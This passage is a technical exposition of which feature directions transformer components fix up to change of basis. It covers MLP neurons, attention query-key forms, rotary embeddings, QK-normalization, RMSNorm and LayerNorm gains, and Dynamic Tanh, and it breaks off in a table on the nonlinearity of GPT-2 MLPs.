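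This works for any number of linearly independent reading directions, as long as the coefficients in H₁ are nonzero and all the ratios differ. If there are fewer directions than dimensions, the method applies within the subspace they span. If several directions share a ratio, it identifies only the subspace those directions span. The method doesn't require a definition of length, because a change of coordinates A turns each eigenvector w into wA⁻¹, which is how reading directions transform.

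An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' reading directions wᵢ cannot be linearly independent. Third derivatives can still help identify these directions. The derivatives form a tensor, here a three-index array, equal to Σᵢ tᵢ wᵢ⊗wᵢ⊗wᵢ for some coefficients tᵢ. Each entry of w⊗w⊗w is the product of three entries of w.

Landsberg (2009), in *Kruskal's theorem*, explains why the third factor matters. A sum of several products of two vectors, such as a single Hessian or Jacobian, never has a unique decomposition into that many products. This is the same freedom as in a change of dictionary. With three factors, Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness, up to order and scale, if the number of terms r satisfies

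r ≤ ½(k₁ + k₂ + k₃) − 1.

Here k₁ is the largest number such that every set of k₁ vectors in the first position is linearly independent, and k₂ and k₃ are defined the same way for the other two positions. If the reading directions are in general position, all three equal d, so the limit is 3d/2 − 1. For d = 768 this allows 1,151 neurons, somewhat more than the number of dimensions but far fewer than 3,072. Landsberg also gives a version for more factors, under which 3,072 neurons would require ninth derivatives. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so lower derivatives might be enough.

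Using many Hessians is more practical than using ninth derivatives. In *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) note that every Hessian is a combination of the same matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. With Hessians from enough points, one can find the space these matrices span and then search it for matrices of the form uuᵀ. They prove that this recovers random reading directions up to sign when the dimension D is large, even if the number of neurons is almost proportional to D². The method must fail at about D²/2 neurons, because the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ then span all symmetric matrices, so the search can't distinguish reading directions from any others.

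At 768 dimensions that ceiling is about 295,000, nearly a hundred times the number of neurons in one layer. The theorem does not cover a trained GPT-2, because it assumes random weights. Its complete version, which also recovers signs and biases, requires an activation function whose second derivative is monotonic near zero, and GELU fails this condition because its second derivative is symmetric around zero. Still, the large number of neurons does not by itself prevent their reading directions from being recovered.

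The same mathematics applies to a stack of several later layers, if one approximates its response to a small added vector θ by a shallow network Σᵢ αᵢuᵢs(rᵢ·θ). The vectors rᵢ are then candidate reading directions for the whole stack, and the choice of s determines which derivatives they have to explain:

- **Linear, s(t) = t.** The fit uses only the Jacobian, a sum of products uᵢrᵢᵀ, so the rᵢ are not unique. The singular value decomposition chooses one solution by requiring the uᵢ and the rᵢ to be orthogonal, which limits their number to d and depends on a standard of length.
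- **Quadratic, s(t) = t².** The fit uses the second derivatives of all the outputs, which form a tensor with terms uᵢ⊗rᵢ⊗rᵢ. Kruskal's theorem can now make the rᵢ unique without requiring them to be orthogonal.
- **Exponential, s(t) = eᵗ − 1.** Derivatives of every order contribute, since the kth derivative contains k copies of rᵢ.

Uniqueness in these cases means only that no other network of the chosen form fits equally well. If the later layers do not have that form, even a unique best fit may not correspond to anything they compute.

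### How many directions the neurons fix

After the first layer of GPT-2 small, 11 more MLPs read from the residual stream. Together they have 11 × 3,072 = 33,792 reading directions, or 44 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions. Fixing a coordinate frame up to scale takes only 769 lines in general position, because the only linear maps that keep all of them in place multiply the whole space by a single number. Someone who knew which neurons corresponded in two copies of the network written in different bases could therefore match their streams up to a scale factor.

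Such a frame lets a researcher locate any vector relative to the neurons, but it is not a basis and does not provide a preferred set of 768 directions.

These neurons also read the first layer's output less directly than the count suggests. A neuron in layer 5 applies its reading direction w to the stream after layers 2 to 4 and the attention heads of layer 5 have added to it. Those additions also depend on the first layer's output, so the neuron's boundary is curved or bent as a function of that output. For small changes to the output around its value on a particular text, the neuron acts as if its reading direction were wJ, which varies from text to text. Here J is the Jacobian of the stream the neuron reads with respect to the first layer's output. The same is true in layer 2, because its attention heads add to the stream before its MLP reads it.

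### The objection from "a and b"

Let a and b be features that are either 0 or 1, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is about cooking". The neuron relu(a + b − 1) outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, which no linear map of a and b could do. Even so, the neuron doesn't single out a and b, because its output depends only on their sum. If s = a + b and t = a − b, the neuron computes relu(s − 1), which doesn't depend on t. Judged by this neuron alone, a dictionary with s and t gives a simpler description than one with a and b.

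The data, rather than the neuron, provide a good reason to prefer a and b, since each is either present or absent, whereas their sum s can be 0, 1 or 2. The data also weaken the constraint from the neuron. On the four possible combinations of a and b, relu(2a + b − 2) gives the same outputs as relu(a + b − 1), so even the sum is fixed only if intermediate values count.

Additional neurons help to some extent. If two more neurons compute "a and c" and "b and c", the sums a + b, a + c and b + c together determine a, because a = ½[(a + b) + (a + c) − (b + c)]. They also determine every other linear combination of the three features, so they make a readable without singling it out. Many such neurons would support a stronger argument. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, and a researcher might notice that 4,950 reading directions are all sums of two items from a list of a hundred. The list would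 then give a very short description of the layer. The case for singling out that list would depend on the pattern across thousands of neurons and on a preference for short descriptions, since each neuron separately singles out only a sum.

A network does not need one neuron per pair, though. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a layer in which each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are present. Shi and colleagues explain that a bias of −1 produces this response. A later linear map can then estimate whether features a and b are both present by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features cause some error, but the average is close to correct if few features are present at once. For m features, the number of neurons grows roughly as m^(2/3), while using one neuron per pair would require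 about m²/2.

In this layer, every reading direction is the sum of a large random collection of features. A second layer with different random subsets could compute the same "and" functions about equally well. Each layer's exact function, including its small errors, fixes its reading directions, even though the subsets were chosen at random. A researcher who took each neuron's reading direction as a feature would therefore get a different set of features from each layer, although the two layers compute nearly the same thing. One could still look for a list of features from which all these sums are built, as in the case of pairs.

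## What attention and its softmax single out

An MLP neuron applies the same reading direction to every text. An attention head compares two positions, so what it reads at one position depends on what the stream holds at others. As in the MLP formulas, write xᵢ for the normalized stream vector at position i. Without biases, the score between positions i and j is

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d_h = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √d_h,

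where d_h is the width of the head, 64 in GPT-2 small. The two matrices affect the score only through the product B = W_QᵀW_K. This product is a bilinear form, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and is linear in each of them.

### The axes inside a head

Take any invertible d_h-by-d_h matrix R, and write R⁻ᵀ for the transpose of its inverse. Replacing W_Q by RW_Q and W_K by R⁻ᵀW_K gives

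(RW_Q)ᵀ(R⁻ᵀW_K) = W_QᵀRᵀR⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K,

so every score stays the same. GPT-2 small has 18,432 query and key rows, and this freedom means that none of them is privileged on its own.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that the scores allow no further freedom. If two attention layers without biases give the same output on every sequence, their heads have the same products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, up to the order of the heads. The theorem requires that these products have the highest rank the head's width allows and that no two heads in a layer share a query-key product. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show that two heads with the same attention weights can divide their output between them in any proportion, which is why the last condition matters.

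In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) prove a similar result and check it on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, and other changes caused large errors. Their formula for a whole model's symmetries is a product of one group per layer, so it does not include rotations of the residual stream, which change every layer at once.

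In GPT-2 small, R has 4,096 free entries per head, or 1/24 of the number of query and key weights in the head. Morrow (2026) derives the general fraction, 1/(2H) for H heads, in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. Splitting attention into more heads therefore leaves a smaller share of the weights undetermined.

The rewrite changes the queries and keys but not the residual stream. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that the rewrite gives no reason to doubt a claim about angles in the stream, but that the angle between two keys is not a property of the model.

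### A head with two keys

This example uses a stream of width 3 and a head of width 2, and it omits normalization and the factor √d_h. W_Q has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and W_K has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The query position holds (2, 1, 5), and the two key positions hold (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0).

| | Original head | After the shear R with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
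| First key | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Second key | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Scores | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Attention weights | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

The angle between the keys grows from 45 to 90 degrees, but the weights do not change.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two weights is the difference between the scores, 3 − 2 = 1. For a query position with vector x, this difference is t = x · (1, −1, 0), and the first weight is 1/(1 + e^(−t)). On this text, the head therefore behaves like a neuron with reading direction (1, −1, 0). If the vector at the second key position were (0, 0, 3) instead, its key would be (3, 0) and the reading direction would be (−2, 1, 0).

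### What the softmax leaves of the scores

In general, for two key positions j and m,

log(aᵢⱼ / aᵢₘ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (xⱼ − xₘ) / √d_h.

For fixed keys, the log ratio of position i's attention weights on positions j and m is linear in xᵢ, just as the log-odds of next tokens are linear in the final vector. But the unembedding rows are the same for every text, while the vector W_QᵀW_K(xⱼ − xₘ) changes with the keys. Across texts, these vectors can point anywhere in the span of W_Q's rows. If a head's keys always fell into two tight clusters, the same direction would recur, but because of the data rather than the softmax. The softmax does privilege the axes of its own input space, one per token position.

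Only differences between keys matter. As *WildCat* (2026) notes, one can subtract the same vector from every key without changing the output. With biases b_Q and b_K, the score before division by √d_h is

xᵢᵀBxⱼ + (W_Kᵀb_Q) · xⱼ + (W_Qᵀb_K) · xᵢ + b_Q · b_K.

The last two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) conclude in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that the key bias is redundant.

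The query bias gives the head one reading direction, W_Kᵀb_Q, that it applies to every key on every text, and R does not affect this direction. However, *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) points out that if all the stream vectors share a constant component, the bilinear form can produce the same term without a bias, and then only the sum of the two is determined.

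### Two subspaces and a pairing

The rows of W_Q span a subspace of reading directions with at most d_h dimensions, and the rows of W_K span another. Mixing the rows with R doesn't change either span, so the head's function determines both subspaces. In GPT-2 small, the query and key maps, like the value map, each discard at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and they can discard different ones.

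The form also pairs each basis of the query subspace with a basis of the key subspace so that the score is a sum of 64 products, one per pair of readings. This formula is equally short for every choice of query basis.

The bilinear form B is usually not an inner product, so it does not define angles. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) explains that if W_Q and W_K were equal, the score from token i to token j would equal the score from j to i, and no token could have a negative score with itself. A head that attends from a pronoun to a name, but not from a name to a pronoun, needs an asymmetric form.

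The singular value decomposition does produce particular directions from B, but it again depends on an inner product, because it requires the directions on each side to be at right angles to one another. Normalization can supply that inner product. The singular directions are then unique up to sign if the singular values, which are their weights in the decomposition, are positive and all different.

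*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines whether these directions correspond to features. It adds an attention head to the toy model of superposition, observes that singular vectors align with features there, and proves conditions for the alignment. Several features can align at once only if they are nearly orthogonal, because singular vectors are orthogonal. The paper derives predictions from the alignment and confirms them in GPT-2 and the Pythia language models. This evidence is indirect, because the predictions could hold for other reasons. A head also has at most 64 singular directions on each side, too few for an overcomplete dictionary.

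### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds position information to the stream, which leaves the freedom to change basis inside each head intact. Llama and Qwen models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The constant of proportionality differs between pairs. The score contains W_QᵀΘW_K, where the rotation Θ depends on the distance between the tokens.

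For R to cancel now, it must commute with Θ at every distance. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so R cannot mix them, and within a pair it can only rotate and scale. Wang and Wang describe the remaining freedom as one nonzero complex number per pair, because multiplying by a complex number rotates and scales the plane. This reduces the free numbers in a head of width 64 from 4,096 to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026) and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* list only the rotations, but scaling a pair up in the query and down in the key also preserves the scores.

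RoPE therefore singles out planes of reading directions, which plain attention does not. Each pair's contribution to the score oscillates with distance at its own frequency, so we can separate the contributions by comparing scores at many distances. The function fixes the plane spanned by a pair's two rows of W_Q, but no particular direction within it. A head of width 64 has 32 such planes on the query side and 32 on the key side.

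Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that these are the only symmetries left on the query-key side, again for typical weights. Their experiment also suggests how arbitrary the axes are in practice. They reinitialized the first attention layer of small image and text models, retrained only that layer from several seeds, and interpolated between the resulting weights, which typically raises the loss. When they matched the order of the heads, about 62 to 91 percent of the rise remained. When they also aligned the axes inside each head, 7 to 12 percent remained.

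The alignment does not change what either model computes, so retraining must have led to different internal axes. But the alignment covered queries, keys, values and outputs together, so the similar results for models with RoPE do not show how much of the improvement came from queries and keys.

### Query-key normalization

Some recent models normalize each query and key before multiplying them, mainly to keep training stable. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, write out the effect. Without RoPE, the score becomes

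sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ G W_K xⱼ / (√d_h · S(W_Q xᵢ) · S(W_K xⱼ)),

where S is the root mean square of a vector's entries and G is a diagonal matrix of learned gains. This is still a bilinear form, except for one scalar per query and one per key. The query's scalar is the same for all keys, so it makes attention more or less concentrated without changing which key wins.

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves that with QK-normalization, scaling a token's vector no longer affects its scores, except through a small constant in the denominator. In a model that has already normalized the residual stream, the head loses information about the overall size of its readings of that vector.

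The same step makes the head's axes less arbitrary. Since S measures the length of W_Q xᵢ, R must now preserve lengths. It must also commute with the gains. *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that with RoPE and typical learned gains, R can only flip the signs of both coordinates in a pair. Individual rows of W_Q and W_K are then privileged up to sign, much like the reading directions of MLP neurons. This requires unequal gains, because with equal gains one could still rotate each pair.

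### Values and outputs

Neither RoPE nor query-key normalization changes the value path, which remains linear for fixed attention weights. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible N, so the axes of the value vectors are arbitrary too.

Even so, the product W_O W_V can single out directions in the stream without any nonlinearity. Unlike a read map alone, it turns stream vectors into stream vectors, so it can have eigenvectors. If W_O W_V v = λv, the head copies v from one position to another, scaled by λ. After a change of coordinates A, the product becomes A W_O W_V A⁻¹ and its eigenvector becomes Av, which is how a feature direction should transform. But each head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 independent eigenvectors with nonzero λ, and some may be complex. A head can also turn one feature into a different one, and then neither has to be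 an eigenvector.

### Many heads and the choice of features

A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and therefore 24 query and key subspaces, each with 64 dimensions. Their dimensions add up to 1,536, twice the width of the stream. A change of coordinates is an invertible 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, and requiring it to map one of these subspaces to itself imposes 64 × 704 = 45,056 conditions. This count suggests that 14 subspaces in general position are enough to rule out every change of coordinates except an overall scaling. Like the MLP neurons, the heads can therefore fix a coordinate frame without supplying 768 preferred directions.

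If the query subspaces of two heads share exactly one line, their overlap singles out that line as a reading direction in any coordinates. But two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share only the zero vector, and judging whether trained subspaces nearly share a line again requires a measure of angle.

Heads that share both subspaces constrain the choice more. Let p₁ and p₂ be two readings at the query position, and r₁ and r₂ two readings at the key position. Suppose one head's score is p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ and another's is p₁r₁ − p₂r₂. Each score alone can be written as a sum of two products in many bases. Only one choice of readings, up to order and scale, lets both scores be written as combinations of the same two products, for the same reason that two Hessians could reveal the reading directions of an MLP.

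*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) compares heads by their bilinear forms, which don't depend on the arbitrary axes. In a standard model with 2.5 billion parameters, the forms had an effective rank of 94 percent of the maximum, and the paper concludes that heads are nearly independent. Heads that are independent in this sense can still share a subspace. In the last example, the two forms are orthogonal as matrices in orthonormal coordinates, although both heads take the same readings.

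Many models also let several query heads share one key map. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that heads in such a group must all use the same rescaling. Sharing therefore means that any change to their internal axes must be made jointly, but it doesn't single out a particular set of axes.

For a dictionary, a head's form becomes a table with one entry for each pair of features, dᵢᵀBdⱼ. Take the earlier directions a for "animal" and c for what distinguishes dogs, and two possible heads:

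| Head | Table for {a, c} | Table for {a, a + c} |
|---|---|---|
| Scores any two animals 1, but two dogs 2 | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) |
| Scores two dogs 1, two other animals 1, and a mixed pair 0 | rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

Someone who wants few interactions between features will choose {a, c} for the first head and {a, a + c} for the second. If a layer contains both heads, exactly one dictionary, up to order and scale, makes both tables diagonal. Its directions are about a + 0.62c and a − 1.62c, and neither stands for "animal", "dog" or "animal except dog".

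## What normalization layers single out

The nonlinearities inside MLPs and attention heads act on readings, which a change of coordinates leaves as they were. Normalization acts on the residual stream itself, before any read map, so it restricts changes of coordinates in a way that GELU and the softmax do not. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm divides x by its root mean square,

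ρ(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d) = ‖x‖/√d,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains need separate treatment, so the first argument leaves them out.

### Why RMSNorm permits only rotations and reflections

A reading direction w turns the normalized stream into the number w·x/ρ(x). After a change of coordinates A, the stream holds Ax, and we need a new reading direction w′ that gives the same number for every x:

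w′·Ax / ρ(Ax) = w·x / ρ(x).

Multiplying both sides by ρ(Ax) gives

w′·Ax = s(x)(w·x), with s(x) = ρ(Ax)/ρ(x).

Here s(x) is the factor by which A stretches x. The left side is linear in x, and it is zero whenever w·x is zero. A linear function with that property must be a constant multiple of w·x, so s(x) equals some constant c wherever w·x isn't zero. Since s(x) is continuous, it equals c for every other nonzero x too. A therefore stretches every vector by c, so it is a rotation or reflection multiplied by c.

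The normalization divides out the common factor c. Real implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which rules out every c except 1. This leaves only O(d) from GL(d). Conversely, *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that every matrix in O(d) works for a whole transformer with RMSNorm.

One matrix that fails is A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate. Let w = (1, −1). Without normalization, the reading direction wA⁻¹ = (½, −1) would reproduce every reading. The table shows what happens with normalization, which here means dividing each vector by its length to keep the numbers simple. This differs from RMSNorm only by a factor of √2.

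| x | Original reading | Ax after normalization | Reading with (½, −1) | Reading with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0 | 0.447 |

The first two rows require the reading direction (1, −1), which then gives the wrong answer in the third.

RMSNorm therefore supplies an inner product. Lengths determine dot products, because x·y = ½(‖x + y‖² − ‖x‖² − ‖y‖²), so a change of coordinates that preserves lengths also preserves angles. The angle between two feature directions is thus a property of the computation with RMSNorm, but not with strictly linear readers. RMSNorm doesn't single out a direction, though, because some rotation takes any unit vector to any other, and the normalization treats the two alike.

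The division also makes it harder for later layers to ignore a direction. Suppose that every read map ignores the second coordinate of a two-dimensional stream. After dividing by the vector's length, the first coordinate is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.71 for (1, 1). The second coordinate still affects the reading because it adds to the length. RMSNorm completely removes only changes that make x itself longer or shorter, and the direction of x differs from text to text.

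### LayerNorm's special direction

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), so no layer that takes the normalized output as input receives that component. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (8, 6, 7) both become (1, −1, 0) before LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation.

A change of coordinates must send this vector to a multiple of itself. Otherwise the rewritten network's LayerNorm would discard a direction that the original network reads. GPT-2 small still permits every rotation of the other 767 dimensions, by the same argument as for RMSNorm. (A can also add any multiple of the all-ones vector to its result, since no reader would notice.)

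LayerNorm singles out the direction of the all-ones vector, but it gives no coordinate a special role, because that vector makes the same angle with every axis.

SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) removes even this restriction by subtracting the mean when a component writes to the stream instead of when it reads. It multiplies the embedding and every write map by the matrix that subtracts the mean. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm, which permits every rotation of all 768 dimensions. The stream still has no component along one special direction, but a rotation can move that direction away from the all-ones vector.

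### What the gains add

If Γ is the diagonal matrix of a normalization's gains, a component with read map W receives WΓx/ρ(x). One can fold the gains into the read map by storing WΓ in place of W and setting every gain to 1. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) does this before rotating a model, because its argument requires a normalization that applies no gains. Once the gains are folded in, RMSNorm permits every change of basis in O(d).

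*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* works out which rotations remain possible if the gains stay in the normalization layer. The paper requires the layer's output, after the gains are applied, to rotate with the stream. A rotation A then changes the gain matrix Γ to AΓA⁻¹, which must be diagonal because the layer stores only one gain per coordinate. With gains of 2 and 1, a 45-degree rotation produces the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which is not diagonal. If all the gains differ, the coordinate axes are the only lines that Γ maps to themselves, so A must send axes to axes. That leaves the signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them.

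Coordinates could still mix, but only if their gains are equal in every normalization layer that reads the stream. The paper checked the stored gains of five released models. Up to 345 coordinates in a single layer shared a gain with another coordinate, but no two coordinates had equal gains in every layer.

LayerNorm also rules out most sign flips. A signed permutation turns the all-ones vector into a vector of 1s and −1s, which is a multiple of the all-ones vector only if all the signs are the same.

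| | Gains folded into the read maps | Gains must follow the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | All rotations and reflections | Reordering and sign flips |
| LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones vector on its line | Reordering, with one sign for the whole vector |

The paper tested these rules by rewriting seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, the text model BERT and a vision transformer. No logit changed by more than about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. These small changes are rounding errors, since the algebra guarantees that the logits stay the same. In a separate control, flipping the signs of GPT-2's coordinates independently at random changed a logit by 105.8. This change comes from the mean subtraction. Random signs send the all-ones vector to a vector almost at right angles to it, so LayerNorm removes the wrong direction. The change isn't evidence about gains, because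 flipping signs leaves a diagonal matrix diagonal.

### A constraint or bookkeeping?

The restriction to signed permutations applies only if the gains must rotate too, which a transformer with RMSNorm doesn't require. We can set every gain in the rotated network to 1 and use WΓA⁻¹ as the read map. The result is an ordinary transformer that has the same architecture and computes the same function.

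The function a network computes doesn't determine its normalization gains. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of every read map that follows it leaves the function unchanged. Two networks can therefore compute the same thing in the same steps, yet coordinate 5 can have a larger gain than coordinate 9 in only one of them. The gains are better understood as part of the reading directions, which are the rows of WΓ rather than those of W. Query-key normalization is different because its gains are followed by a dot product, with no trainable matrix to absorb them.

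Folding has drawbacks. In GPT-2, an unembedding with the final gains folded in could no longer share its matrix with the embedding. The AdamW optimizer keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, and after a general rotation these averages would need off-diagonal entries that AdamW doesn't store. Someone who wants to resume training, or to compare individual coordinates between two copies of a model, therefore has good reason to use only signed permutations. These drawbacks affect storage and training but don't change what a later layer receives.

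An optimizer can also take each training step in a rotated coordinate system. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) do this in *ARO* and report a speedup of 1.3 to 1.35 times over AdamW. They suggest that much of the benefit of such methods comes from exploiting symmetries like those of the residual stream.

If the gains gave coordinates lasting roles, one might expect those roles to match across separately trained models, up to order and sign. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport* compares Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from different pretraining runs. It fits several kinds of map from one model's activations to the other's and tests them on new text. Permutations, with or without signs, did worse than always predicting the average, with an R² of about −0.7. A rotation reached 0.15, and an unrestricted linear map reached 0.47. Only 15 of the 1,536 coordinates had the same partner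 and sign across four different sets of prompts.

The two models compute different functions, so none of these maps could be exact. Still, the result gives little reason to think that explicit gains lead separate training runs to the same axes. Theus and colleagues first folded the gains, then aligned independently trained GPT-2 models by rotating the stream and matching neurons and heads. After this alignment, they could interpolate between the models' weights with little rise in loss.

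### Compression by rotation

SliceGPT and QuaRot both use the freedom to rotate the stream to make released models more efficient to run. SliceGPT chooses a rotation that aligns the axes with the stream's main directions of variation, then deletes the axes with the least variation. When Ashkboos and colleagues sliced Llama-2 70B at a level of 25 percent, its perplexity rose from 3.32 to 4.60. They also tried simply deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms, which raised perplexity into the thousands after a few deletions.

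The activations determine these main directions, and normalization only supplies the inner product needed to define them. The directions also differ from block to block, so SliceGPT gives each block its own rotation and adds a matrix to the path between blocks to convert from one rotation to the next.

QuaRot instead addresses the extreme values that a few coordinates of the stream take, which make it hard to store activations in 4 bits. It multiplies the stream by a randomized Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix that spreads each coordinate evenly over many others. In four dimensions, for example, such a matrix can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Ashkboos and colleagues plotted the MLP inputs in one layer of Llama-2 7B and found no extreme values after the rotation. In their 4-bit version of Llama-2 70B, perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

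The function therefore doesn't require extreme coordinates, even though training produced them. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to vision transformers, after converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm as in SliceGPT.

In QuaRot, normalization also differs from the other nonlinearities in how much computation a rotation adds. Rotating the stream adds none when the model runs, because the weights on both sides absorb the rotation. An MLP's hidden activations come out of an activation function, so the matrix before that function can't absorb a rotation, and QuaRot has to apply the rotation as an extra step. Queries and keys also need an extra step because of rotary position embeddings.

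### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The inner product disappears if a model can do without the division. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed the division from four trained GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalization with a fixed number, its average over tokens, which left only a linear map and a bias. Doing this everywhere at once wrecked the models, so they replaced one normalization at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total. The table gives the average loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for these models and for models fine-tuned equally long with nothing removed.

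| GPT-2 model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model's median loss was close to the original's, but very high losses on a few sequences raised its average to 130.

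With a fixed divisor, every component reads the residual stream linearly. After the mean subtraction and gains are folded into the neighbouring matrices, any invertible change of basis A leaves the network's output the same if the weights are adjusted to match, so the symmetry group is again GL(d). The angle between two feature directions is therefore a property of the computation in the original GPT-2 but not in the version without LayerNorm, although the two models predict text almost equally well.

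Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. Their results support the narrower claim that a GPT-2 model can learn to work without it, but the original models do use its division step. For example, three neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium each write a large vector that changes all the logits by about the same amount, which the softmax cancels. These neurons can still make the model less confident, because a longer residual stream vector makes the final normalization shrink everything else. When the researchers fixed each neuron's activation at its average, the loss rose in the original model but stayed the same in the one without LayerNorm.

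Another test measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small directly changes the logit of the correct next token. The exact method removes the head's output from the final residual stream and normalizes again. A common shortcut reuses the divisor from before the removal, and its error averaged 49 percent of the size of the true effect. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear.

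Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate how replacing a residual stream vector partway through the network would change the output. Other nonlinearities must therefore cause most of the error in those estimates.

### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced normalization with Dynamic Tanh, which turns each coordinate xᵢ into γᵢ tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ, where α is one learned number for the whole layer. They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, and the final losses were within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm.

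This change has the opposite effect on the symmetry group. The argument about MLP activation functions now applies to the stream's coordinates, so tanh permits only reordering and sign flips, apart from a common scale that α can absorb. Because each dimension has exactly one tanh, the function singles out a complete basis for the stream, which neither the neurons nor the attention heads did. Features still may not align with that basis, just as they may not align with neurons.

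*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates. The derivative of yᵢ = xᵢ/ρ(x) with respect to xᵢ is (1 − yᵢ²/d)/ρ(x). Replacing ρ(x), which depends on all the coordinates, with a constant and solving for yᵢ gives a tanh of xᵢ alone, so this replacement ties the function to the axes.

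Other functions that act on each coordinate separately also work. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve, outperforms LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA. A model's performance is therefore weak evidence of whether its normalization or replacement function singles out the stream's coordinates.

How strongly a tanh singles out the axes depends on the size of its inputs. With α = 1, it maps (1, 1) and (√2, 0), which have equal length, to vectors of length 1.08 and 0.89. If both inputs are a tenth of that size, the output lengths differ by only 0.3 percent, because tanh is almost linear near zero.

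Zhu and colleagues plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained image and speech models. Each token's points lay on a straight line, since LayerNorm divides all of a token's coordinates by the same number. In the deeper layers, the points for many tokens together often formed an S-shaped curve. About 99 percent of the points fell on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, and only a few coordinates had extreme values. If activations in a model with Dynamic Tanh are similar, one could mix most of its coordinates with little error, and the tanh would mainly single out the few extreme ones.

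## How nonlinear the later layers of trained models are

In practice, an activation function constrains reading directions only as far as its MLP departs from a linear map on real text.

### Replacing an MLP with a matrix

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured how nonlinear the MLPs are in two GPT-2 models and four Pythia models by replacing one MLP at a time with a linear map. For each layer, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs (after normalization) and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and used regularized least squares to fit a matrix and bias that predict the outputs from the inputs. Balogh then measured the model's perplexity on other text with that MLP replaced. The table shows the increase in perplexity for the layers where it was smallest and largest, counting from layer 0.

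| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
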